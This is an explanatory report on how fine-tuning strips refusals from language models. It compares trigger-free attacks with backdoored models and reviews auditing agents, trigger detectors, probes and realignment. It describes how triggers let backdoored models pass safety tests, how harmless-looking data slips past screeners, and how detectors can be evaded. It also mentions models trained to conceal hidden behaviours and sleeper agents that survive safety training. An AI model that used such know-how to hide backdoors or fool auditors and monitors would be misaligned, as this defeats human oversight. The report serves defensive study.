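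Data selection also has a large effect outside text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning on benign recordings selected for closeness to harmful ones raised the share of successful jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87 percent. The kind of closeness that mattered most depended on the encoder, the component that converts sound into a form the language model can process, so a list of dangerous examples compiled for one model may be of little use for another.

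### Ordinary fine-tuning of newer models

Ordinary benign fine-tuning sometimes does no measurable damage. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 5,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 82 to 95 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and went from 100 to 99 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When a small part of the training data was openly harmful, the two models refused only 4 and 6 percent of the requests.

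The survey also repeated an attack by Xie and colleagues that is designed to break refusal using only harmless questions and answers. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74 to 6 percent and Qwen's from 100 to 22 percent. The test used only 50 requests, but these drops are too large to be sampling noise. It identified refusals by their wording, so some of the responses counted as successful attacks may have been useless.

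Guo and colleagues found much greater damage from ordinary Alpaca data, and the amount depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered and its score on MMLU, a benchmark related to MMLU-Pro on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Benign fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
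|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by a fifth, and training on 5,000 lowered it to nearly chance level. A developer would normally discard a model this damaged, so these results are weak evidence about competent fine-tuning. But general damage can't fully explain the rise in harmful compliance, because Qwen's rose from 7 to 64 percent after training on 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell by only about 6 percent.

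LoRA prevented the damage at 100 examples but not always at 5,000. With 5,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45 percent of harmful requests while keeping most of its ability, whereas the survey found no loss of refusal after LoRA training on the same number of Alpaca examples. The models and tests differ, and Guo and colleagues trained for longer, so neither result represents benign fine-tuning in general.

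The type of fine-tuning also complicates a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who tested the older datasets on three newer models. The figures are average harmfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Implicitly harmful (Qi and colleagues) | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
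| Benign, selected (He and colleagues) | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Benign, ordinary Alpaca | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Benign, initially often refused (Wang and colleagues) | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |

The 2023 and 2024 datasets hardly affected these models, but the training method, rather than greater resistance in newer models, could account for much of the difference from earlier results. Wang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, while the main 2023 experiments changed all the weights, and LoRA protected refusal well in small training runs elsewhere. The test may also have left out the obedient persona, which would weaken the implicitly harmful data in particular.

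The benign data that Wang and colleagues designed did far more damage, but still much less than openly harmful data. After training on the benign data, Llama-3.1-8B answered 94 percent of the AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, but its average rating of 2.82 means that many of those answers were not seriously harmful. It refused 3.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 3.0 percent before training.

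### When nobody intends harm

Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor school pupils and accidentally makes it stop refusing harmful requests. The developer could easily miss this, because the model might still tutor well. Calling it an attack seems wrong, since there is no attacker.

Li and colleagues distinguish a fine-tuning attack, which is an act, from safety alignment drift, which is an outcome. In a fine-tuning attack, someone manipulates the data, the weight changes or the training interface to push a model outside its safety limits. Safety alignment drift is a marked departure from the model's original safety behaviour that needs no trigger and can happen with or without an attacker. The tutoring company caused drift without an attack, but someone who chose the same dataset to weaken refusal would be causing the same drift through an attack.

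This usage is sensible, but it means that nobody can identify an attack from the model alone. Two people who run the same training on the same data get the same weights, apart from random variation, whatever their reasons, so a loss of refusal is not evidence of malice. Intent makes no difference when measuring a model's resistance to tampering, and TamperBench scores benign and harmful fine-tuning the same way.

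Benign and harmful data may change the weights in different ways. Wang and colleagues compared the changes in one type of weight matrix early in training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The change from their refusal-lowering benign data had a similarity of 0.62 to the change from ordinary benign data, but only 0.14 and 0.30 to the changes from two openly harmful datasets. Ordinary benign data scored almost the same against those harmful datasets, at 0.11 and 0.29. This small gap between the two kinds of benign data widened somewhat when the researchers looked only at the weights where their changes differed most. Still, most of the change that the refusal-lowering data made to these matrices looked like ordinary fine-tuning.

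The fine-tuner's intent matters most for whether the model's refusals get repaired. The tutoring company wants its model to refuse harmful requests and would add safety examples to the training data. In the 2023 experiments, adding them cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after Alpaca training from 31.8 percent to about 20 percent, and Guo and colleagues restored refusal completely by training on safety examples afterwards. These repairs are easy, but whoever controls the weights has to make them, and an attacker has no reason to.

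## What safety tests and data screening can see

Someone has to notice that a model has lost its refusals before anyone can repair it. A safety test could reveal the loss by giving the finished model harmful requests and examining its answers. Data screening could find harmful training data before the model learns from it.

A safety test normally uses ordinary harmful requests, so it measures whether a model complies when no trigger is present. It can expose damage from trigger-free fine-tuning whatever data caused it, because the tester doesn't need to see the data. A backdoored model can pass the same test because it still refuses when the trigger is absent.

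Data screeners can flag openly harmful data in both styles of attack, because a harmful request paired with a harmful answer looks harmful with or without a trigger. Implicitly harmful and benign data contain little for them to flag. An attacker can therefore use a trigger to help get past safety testers and harmless-looking data to help get past screeners.

### A test of two models

This example uses invented figures. Model A was fine-tuned in a trigger-free attack and complies with 85 percent of harmful requests. Model B has a backdoor and complies with 5 percent of them without the trigger and 80 percent with it. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger gives each model 100 ordinary harmful prompts.

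Model A will comply with about 85 of the prompts and Model B with about 5. These counts will vary by chance, usually between 78 and 92 for A and between 1 and 9 for B. If the tester passes any model that complies with at most 10 prompts, A fails every time and B passes about 99 times in 100.

Testing the original model as well helps only a little. Suppose the original complies with 2 percent of harmful requests. In about one in twenty tests of 100 harmful requests, it would comply with five or more, so a count of 5 for Model B is weak evidence of tampering. A test with thousands of prompts would establish that B is slightly worse than the original, but B's measured compliance would still be 5 percent.

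How often Model B complies in use depends on how many harmful requests contain the trigger. If that share is $q$, overall compliance is

$$0.05(1-q)+0.80q = 0.05+0.75q$$

None of the tester's prompts contain the trigger, so $q=0$. If one harmful request in a hundred contained it, overall compliance would be 5.75 percent, and about one in fifteen would have to contain it for compliance to reach 10 percent. Someone monitoring B's average behaviour would therefore see little sign of the attack, even though an attacker who always used the trigger would get 80 percent compliance. If the trigger is a date, tests run under earlier dates would not reveal the harmful behaviour.

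Model A is more compliant than the other model at every value of $q$, but an ordinary test detects only Model A.

### Why guessing the trigger fails

A tester who suspects a backdoor could add random phrases to the prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token phrases is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25\times10^{14}$$

At a thousand phrases per second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years, even if the tester knew the trigger was three tokens long. The trigger might be longer, or it might be a writing style or a date, and a search through short phrases would miss it.

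Detectors that inspect a model's weights or activations can avoid blindly guessing triggers, but recovering the trigger itself has proved difficult. Entrants in a 2023 contest on detecting Trojans (another name for backdoors) did little better than chance at extracting the triggers, according to a LessWrong post, *what progress have we made on automated auditing*.

Asking the model whether it has a hidden behaviour is no more dependable. Anthropic built AuditBench, a 2026 test set for auditing methods, from 56 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and further training made the models less likely to disclose it when asked.

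### A backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a real model could behave like Model B. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo contrastively, to give harmful answers when the trigger was present and refuse when it was absent, and then tested it on their 330 harmful requests with and without the trigger. They scored the responses with several tools, three of which appear below.

| Responses counted as harmful (percent) | GPT-4 judge | Refusal-phrase matching | OpenAI's moderation tool |
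|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| After trigger-free attack, no trigger | 91.8 | 90.9 | 10.3 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Backdoored model, with trigger | 63.3 | 56.7 | 7.3 |

The GPT-4 judge rated 14 of the backdoored model's responses to plain requests as harmful, compared with 6 of the original's. Adding the trigger produced another 195 harmful responses. The researchers did not report how the original model responded to the trigger, but it was a few arbitrary words, and in similar tests on Llama and Gemma, such words had no effect before fine-tuning.

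A safety test can also fail because its judge misses harmful responses, as the last column shows. After the trigger-free attack, the moderation tool flagged only a tenth of the responses as harmful, while GPT-4 gave more than nine tenths of the same responses its highest harm rating. Moderation tools mainly detect offensive or explicit content, which clear instructions for committing fraud may not contain.

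A common defence is for the provider to add its own safety examples to a customer's training data. In the experiment, this cut the harmfulness rate of the trigger-free attack from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. The backdoored model had also trained on safety examples, but its rate with the trigger was still 63.3 percent. A provider that doesn't know the trigger can only add refusals of requests without it. Those refusals improve the model's score on the provider's own safety test, but they don't teach the model to refuse when the trigger is present.

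GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but the gap between the two conditions was even wider for the backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat described earlier, which has open weights.

### Screening the training data

How easy it is to screen out openly harmful examples depends on the screening tool. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful answers from their trigger-free attack.

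| Tool | Harmful requests flagged (percent) | Harmful answers flagged (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17 | 21 |
| Perspective | 4 | 17 |
| Detoxify | 6 | 27 |

The researchers' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its highest harm rating, so a more capable model could easily recognize the harm. As far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks set off OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data at the time.

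A trigger is unlikely to hide openly harmful data from a capable screener, because it adds a few words or some context to the request but leaves the harmful answer in place. Screeners need to check the answer because safety examples also contain harmful requests. A tool that judged only the requests would reject the data that teach a model to refuse.

Some screeners flag implicitly harmful data and others don't, as the conflicting results on the obedient-identity examples showed. Even when a screener correctly classifies every example in a dataset as benign, fine-tuning on that dataset can still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

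In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran a more recent version of OpenAI's moderation tool on the datasets for eight published attacks. It flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged 10.75 percent of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset of helpful answers. A provider that rejected any dataset with flagged examples would therefore have rejected HelpSteer and accepted most of the attacks.

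Researchers have found that screening examples one at a time has limits, because a dataset can be harmful as a whole even when no single example in it is. Screening also requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which honest customers may not want for privacy or commercial reasons.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues tried to overcome these limits by combining both checks. They built an auditing agent by giving Claude Sonnet 4 tools to investigate a fine-tuned model before the provider makes it available. The agent had access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

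The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models and run code. It could also run the 330-request safety test, either as standard or modified based on what it had found in the data. For instance, if it noticed a likely trigger, it could add that trigger to every test request and directly measure how often the model complied. At the end of each audit, the agent gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10, and any score above a chosen threshold counted as a detection.

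The researchers fine-tuned 13 GPT models through OpenAI's service, eight with published attacks and five with benign data. For each combination of tools, they audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the percentage of attacked-model audits that detected an attack when the threshold allowed 0, 1 or 5 percent false alarms.

| Tools available to the agent | 0% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
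|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questions to the models only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Training data, questions and adaptable safety test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The above with dataset summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The above with dataset summaries and code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

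Without the training data, the agent's questioning of the models was almost useless because it didn't know what to ask. Reading the data and adapting the safety test to it worked much better, since the data often revealed the conditions under which the model would comply.

The paper's headline result is a 56.2 percent detection rate at 1 percent false alarms, but that figure is fragile because it allows only one false alarm in 100 benign audits. Without the ability to run code, the agent detected only 4.2 percent of attacks at that level, yet at 5 percent false alarms the two versions were almost equal. A few high scores for harmless models account for most of the difference at 1 percent. The results at 5 percent are more reliable, and they suggest that a well-equipped agent catches somewhat more than half of these attacks. However, they are based on only five benign datasets, and a provider's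 customers would upload a much greater variety.

False alarms would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are attacks. An agent with a 56.2 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 56 of the attacks and wrongly flag 999 honest jobs. About one alarm in nineteen would point to a real attack, so the provider would need a further check before blocking anyone.

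Repeated audits are one affordable way to do this. An audit that used only the training data and questions cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Running ten such audits of a model, then having another agent review them and investigate further, raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 percent. The choice of auditor also matters. With the same two tools and 1 percent false alarms, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 percent of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 percent. Both are 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

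### Which attacks the agent caught

With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It gave the backdoored model some of the highest average risk scores. A trigger usually has to appear many times in the training data for a model to learn it, so an auditor who reads the data has many chances to notice it. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent also recognised the pattern from material about sleeper agents in its own training data. They expect subtler triggers to be harder to find.

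In one audit, the backdoored model gave harmful responses to 6.3 percent of ordinary test requests and 40.3 percent of those that carried the trigger. A model trained on Alpaca gave harmful responses to 7.3 percent of ordinary requests. The two started from different GPT models, but a tester who saw only these ordinary results would have had no reason to single out the backdoored one. In audits of three other attacks, the rate of harmful responses was between 0.7 and 14.3 percent on ordinary requests and between 31.3 and 51.0 percent after the auditing agent adapted the test to the attack.

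The audit of the obedient-identity attack helps to settle whether that attack is really trigger-free. The agent tested a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on the ten examples from 2023. It reported these harmful response rates:

| Harmful responses (percent) | Ordinary system prompt | Obedient persona in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 10 | 84 |

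The persona counts as a trigger under the definition of a trigger-based attack, and its leakage is 10 percentage points. An ordinary safety test would have missed most of the damage. This is one audit of one closed model, but it gives good reason to doubt that the high rates reported for this attack in 2023 apply to plain requests.

The agent had the least success with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even though the training data contain no visible sign of them. In one audit, the standard test did not reveal the attack either, because the attacked model's harmfulness rate was 4.3 percent, slightly below the original model's 5.3 percent.

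Some of the false alarms were partly correct. The agent got the Alpaca-trained model to comply with a disguised harmful request that the original model refused. The researchers had labelled the Alpaca-trained model benign, so a high risk score for it counted as an error even when the agent had found real damage. A provider would probably want to know about that damage, so the agent would be somewhat more useful than its false-alarm rates suggest.

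### Which checks exist for open weights

Someone who privately fine-tunes downloaded weights can skip all these checks. The auditing agent, for example, was designed for a provider that runs the training and can withhold the finished model.

Anyone who downloads a published model can run a safety test on it. If the publisher has named the original model, the downloader can test that too and compare the two. This should expose a publisher who has used a trigger-free attack to remove a model's refusals but presents the model as intact.

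The downloader usually can't read the training data, however. Publishers may describe or release the data, but the downloader can't easily confirm that they trained on what they released. In the auditing experiments, the agent without access to the data was closest to the downloader's position. It detected 19.4 percent of attacks with the standard safety test and 1.4 percent by questioning the models, both at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Those experiments used attacks chosen for being hard to detect, so the detection rates would be much higher for crude attacks that remove refusal.

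Li and colleagues describe attackers who upload only a backdoored adapter, the small file of weight changes that LoRA produces, for other people to merge into their own models. A safety test of the original model would miss the backdoor, so the downloader needs to test the merged model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) explains that shared models are attractive targets because training is expensive enough that many people reuse the same model, and a single backdoor can reach all of them.

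Qi and colleagues suggest that the licence for an open-weight model could require anyone who fine-tunes it to pass safety checks before releasing the result. They acknowledge that such terms would be hard to enforce. The checks could still help a careful publisher catch accidental damage, but a malicious publisher could ignore the licence or release a backdoored model that passes the checks.

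## Finding and removing a hidden trigger

A person who downloads a model and suspects a backdoor usually has the weights but neither the training data nor the trigger. Detectors for this situation rely on side effects of learning a trigger, such as memorised training examples or unusual changes to the weights. Researchers have mostly tested them on backdoors that make a model print a hostile sentence, agree with a user's mistakes or write insecure code. Few tests cover backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so many of the success rates below may not apply to these backdoors.

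### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training data. Researchers at Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The scanner they present in *The Trigger in the Haystack* exploits this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, so that the model leaks a variety of training text.
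2. It collects strings that recur in the leaked text and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three typical effects of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output departs from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest combined effect.
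4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen.

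The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a reconstructed trigger that looked nothing like the real one. However, an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and the researchers didn't test that.

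In the five hostile-sentence models that the scanner missed, the trigger either never became a candidate or didn't reach the top ten. The method also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own backdoored model.

The scanner would probably need changes to detect a backdoor that removes refusal. It tries candidate triggers on harmless questions, which a safety-trained model answers with or without a trigger, so even the correct trigger might make little difference. Harmful requests would reveal the difference but could reverse one of the three effects, because refusals are formulaic and a trigger that replaces them with full answers may make the output less predictable. BAIT, an older detector that the researchers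 used for comparison, has a more basic problem because it reconstructs a fixed output, while a model that has stopped refusing gives a different answer to each request.

With a refusal backdoor, the defender knows what behaviour to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether a defender can work back from a known behaviour to its trigger. They learned steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal activations) that produced the backdoored behaviour without the trigger, then compared these vectors with known concepts to work out what the trigger was about. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Refusal backdoors could be especially difficult for this method, because cancelling the model's own refusal direction also produces compliance. A search for a vector that produces compliance might therefore find one that cancels the refusal direction and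 reveals nothing about the trigger.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method for finding a trigger by examining the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The defender needs the original model and about six ordinary fine-tuned versions of it. The method is based on the assumption that a model can learn to react to a particular token only if fine-tuning changes how its early layers process that token.

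Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned version. Let $x_k$ be the typical input that token $k$ produces at that matrix, measured in the original model. The size of the change for that token is

$$s_k = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Ranking tokens by $s_k$ doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same original model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the same token's scores among clean fine-tunes:

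$$z_k = \frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose one token scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 11.5 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1, so its $z_k$ is only 0.5. Another token scores 4, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its $z_k$ is 6 and it is the better candidate for the trigger. The method ranks tokens by their highest $z_k$ in the early layers and reports the first one that looks like a word or a substantial part of one.

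For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the reported token was part of the trigger. A simpler version of the method only detects whether a model has a backdoor. It initially gave false alarms on two of six clean models because they had been trained more gently than the models used for calibration. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

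Snigdha Chandan Khilar, who developed the method, then tried to defeat it. The method recovered none of 16 triggers when the backdoor lay deeper in the network than the scan reached and the scanned layers had been disguised. It also failed on both trigger designs for which Khilar trained models to keep the trigger's score low, and those backdoors still worked every time. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network. Reporting several candidates might therefore reveal the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

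The tested models had at most about half a billion parameters, and their backdoor made them agree with users' mistakes. The paper cites a different weight-based detector that performed much worse on larger models. It always scored backdoored versions above clean ones on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but did so only 65 percent of the time on models with 7 billion (guessing would give 50 percent).

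Any method that reads weights also has theoretical limits. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs certain simple networks directly can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find. Those proofs don't settle whether the same is possible in fine-tuned language models, because an attacker who fine-tunes must install a backdoor that the model can learn through training. According to one argument the paper cites, any trigger a model can learn this way can also be reconstructed from its weights. Khilar's results fit that argument for ordinary attacks, but they also show that a particular method of reading the weights can miss evidence that is still there.

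### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_\ell^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $h_\ell^{\phi}(x)$ is the clean model's, the training minimises

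$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\phi}(x_i)-h_\ell^{s}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect model except its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. Prompts related to the trigger should rank near the top.

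In one test, the trigger was a user's obsession with a particular series of novels. The defender's prompts didn't include this trigger, but some were about the novels and others showed obsession with fictional series in general. These two groups scored 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above the average, respectively. Someone reading the list would have a good chance of guessing what connected them.

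The researchers tested eight backdoored models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. Three had jailbreak backdoors, which makes them among the most relevant tests for lost refusal. On these three models, prompts containing the trigger scored 65, 95 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The signal is very strong, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't produce those prompts.

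Two of the three jailbreak triggers were arbitrary strings, so no related topic could lead the defender to them. These models' activations differed from the clean model's on harmful requests. This difference might be a sign of tampering, but any two models with separate safety training will handle such requests somewhat differently. The researchers have no formal way to tell the two explanations apart.

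The study reports rankings and standardised scores but no false-alarm rate for whole models. The defender's pool contained 518 groups of prompts, and if clean scores follow a bell curve, about 26 groups would land in the top 5 percent for any model. Someone still has to decide whether the top groups point to a backdoor. Each audit also requires its own fine-tuning run, which is a lot of computation for routine use.

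Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by training the novel-series backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the topic's rank fell from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13 percent of the time. At a milder setting, the topic ranked 31st and the backdoor worked 48 percent of the time. An attacker who can repeat a request might accept that rate, so the result shows that evading the detector makes the backdoor less reliable, but not that evasion is impractical. A LessWrong post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes a more direct kind of evasion, which trains the model to match a clean model's activations on the poisoned examples themselves.

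Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many separate features. Kumar applied one to the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The best feature fired only on triggered prompts, but on just 25 percent of them, which was the most the scoring rule allowed. The rule counted a feature as active only on its top 5 percent of 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. A bigger limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature using prompts already labelled as triggered, which a defender looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

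### Watching for the trigger in use

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to detect its use with probes or input filters. These methods suit a company that runs a model it obtained elsewhere, because the attacker has to send the trigger to the company's system, where the company can see every prompt.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In its linear form, it multiplies the activations $h(x)$ by a fixed set of weights $w$ and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold:

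$$w\cdot h(x) > t$$

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes of this kind for the sleeper agents. They found $w$ by comparing activations on generic pairs of contrasting statements, so they didn't need examples of the trigger. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99 percent, which means the probe almost always scores a random prompt on which the model misbehaves higher than a random one on which it doesn't. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so the AUROC alone doesn't determine it.

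It's unclear how well such probes would detect a backdoor that disables refusal. The sleeper agents had learned to switch to hostile or insecure behaviour, and a probe may pick up on that switch, but a refusal backdoor could look different internally. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger makes the model represent a harmful request much as it represents a harmless one. A probe that detects harmful requests could therefore miss those that carry the trigger. A probe for the trigger itself might still work, because the same study found that the model's representations of triggered requests stay clearly separate from those of the same requests without the trigger.

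BEAT, which Yi and colleagues published in 2025, detects triggers for backdoors that disable a model's refusals, and it needs no access to the model's internals. It pairs each incoming prompt with a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model becomes much less likely to refuse that request, the incoming prompt probably contains a trigger, and the operator can block it. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because the attacker includes it in the prompt.

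BEAT should work best when the trigger is in the user's prompt and affects any harmful request that comes with it. If the trigger is a date in the system prompt, the model may already have stopped refusing BEAT's test request, so the user's prompt would make no further difference. BEAT could also miss a trigger that works only for certain subjects if the test request is about something else. An attacker who runs the model privately can leave BEAT out.

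Deleting a known trigger from incoming prompts would leave other ways to activate the backdoor. In the pruning study, trigger words that the attacker had not used in training also produced harmful answers. Moving the trigger to a different place in the prompt made little difference.

### Why trigger-free models escape most detectors

Most of these methods rely on a contrast between two behaviours of the same model. A trigger-free attack leaves no such contrast, because the model complies with harmful requests whatever else the prompt contains. In the earlier notation, adding any candidate text $\tau$ leaves the compliance rate almost unchanged, so $T(\theta')\approx U(\theta')$. The table shows what this predicts for each detector, though researchers have not tested these predictions directly.

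| Detector | Contrast it relies on | Likely result for a trigger-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's memory scanner | Answers with and without a candidate trigger | No candidate changes the answers much, though leaked training text could include openly harmful examples |
| Weight-only method | One token that fine-tuning affected unusually strongly | No trigger token to recover |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Suspect and clean model on unusual prompts | Possible differences on harmful requests |
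| Sleeper-agent probes | Normal and triggered activations | No switch between them to detect |
| BEAT | Refusal of a test request with and without the incoming prompt | The model already complies, so there is no drop |

A clean result from a trigger detector is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. A model that never refuses could pass several of these checks, but an ordinary safety test would expose it immediately. Someone checking an unfamiliar model needs both a trigger detector and a safety test.

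The ambiguous term "triggerless" can hide this gap. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair backdoored models, uses the term for backdoors activated by a topic or a sentence structure instead of a fixed phrase. A defence that handles "triggerless" attacks in that sense may not work on a model that has stopped refusing altogether.

### Comparing weights to notice both styles

Both kinds of attack change the weights, so comparing a model with the original can reveal either. The simplest method is to compare the files. If a publisher claims to be redistributing an unaltered model, any difference from the developer's release disproves the claim. This check requires no test prompts or assumptions about what the attacker did. It doesn't work for a model that the publisher openly describes as fine-tuned, since its weights should differ from the original's, or for compressed copies, which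 differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

For openly fine-tuned models, the defender has to work out what the changes do. *Watch the Weights* (2025) attempts this without any of the fine-tuning data. It breaks the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \lambda_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The directions with the largest $\lambda_k$ should reflect what fine-tuning added, so a monitor can flag prompts that activate them unusually strongly. According to the weight-only paper's review of related work, the method detects 56 to 100 percent of backdoor prompts with at most 1 percent false alarms, but it can identify only behaviours that occur in the prompts used to calibrate it.

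That limitation is a bigger problem for trigger-based attacks. The defender can find out whether a model has lost refusal in general by putting ordinary harmful requests in the calibration set, but can identify a hidden trigger only if the set contains that trigger or something close to it. Trigger-free damage should therefore be easier to interpret, even with a method that covers both styles.

Benign training data could make weakened refusal harder to recognise from the weights. Wang and colleagues used benign data that lowered refusal, and training on it changed the weights in much the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning did. A weight comparison would show that someone had fine-tuned the model, but it might not show that refusal had weakened.

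Activation-matched fine-tuning could detect both styles for a different reason. Its ordinary training prompts contain few harmful requests, so the clean model may never learn to imitate the suspect's compliance with them. The suspect would then differ from the clean model on harmful requests even without a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues nonetheless limit the method's scope to behaviour with a narrow activation condition, because the clean model would copy any behaviour that is common in the training prompts. For plain loss of refusal, reading the suspect's answers to harmful requests takes less work and is easier to interpret.

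### What realignment can repair

Someone who has the original model can use it instead of repairing the altered one. Repair matters when the altered model has useful skills that the original lacks, or when the original is no longer available. The usual repair is realignment, or new safety training on harmful requests paired with refusals.

Realignment suits trigger-free damage because it trains the model on the kind of requests it now answers wrongly. As described earlier, Guo and colleagues repaired a model with just ten safety examples. That model had lost its refusals through benign fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that ten examples would be enough after an openly harmful attack.

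A backdoored model already refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so realignment on those requests has much less to correct than it does in a trigger-free model. Suppose the trigger-free model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.15, and the backdoored model gives it 0.95. The gradient on that token's output score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.85 for the trigger-free model and 0.05 for the backdoored one, a 17-fold difference. The backdoored model would produce a large gradient only on requests that contain the unknown trigger.

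Some backdoors survive realignment, as Hubinger and colleagues found with their sleeper agents in 2024. According to Microsoft researchers who described that work, one type of safety training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

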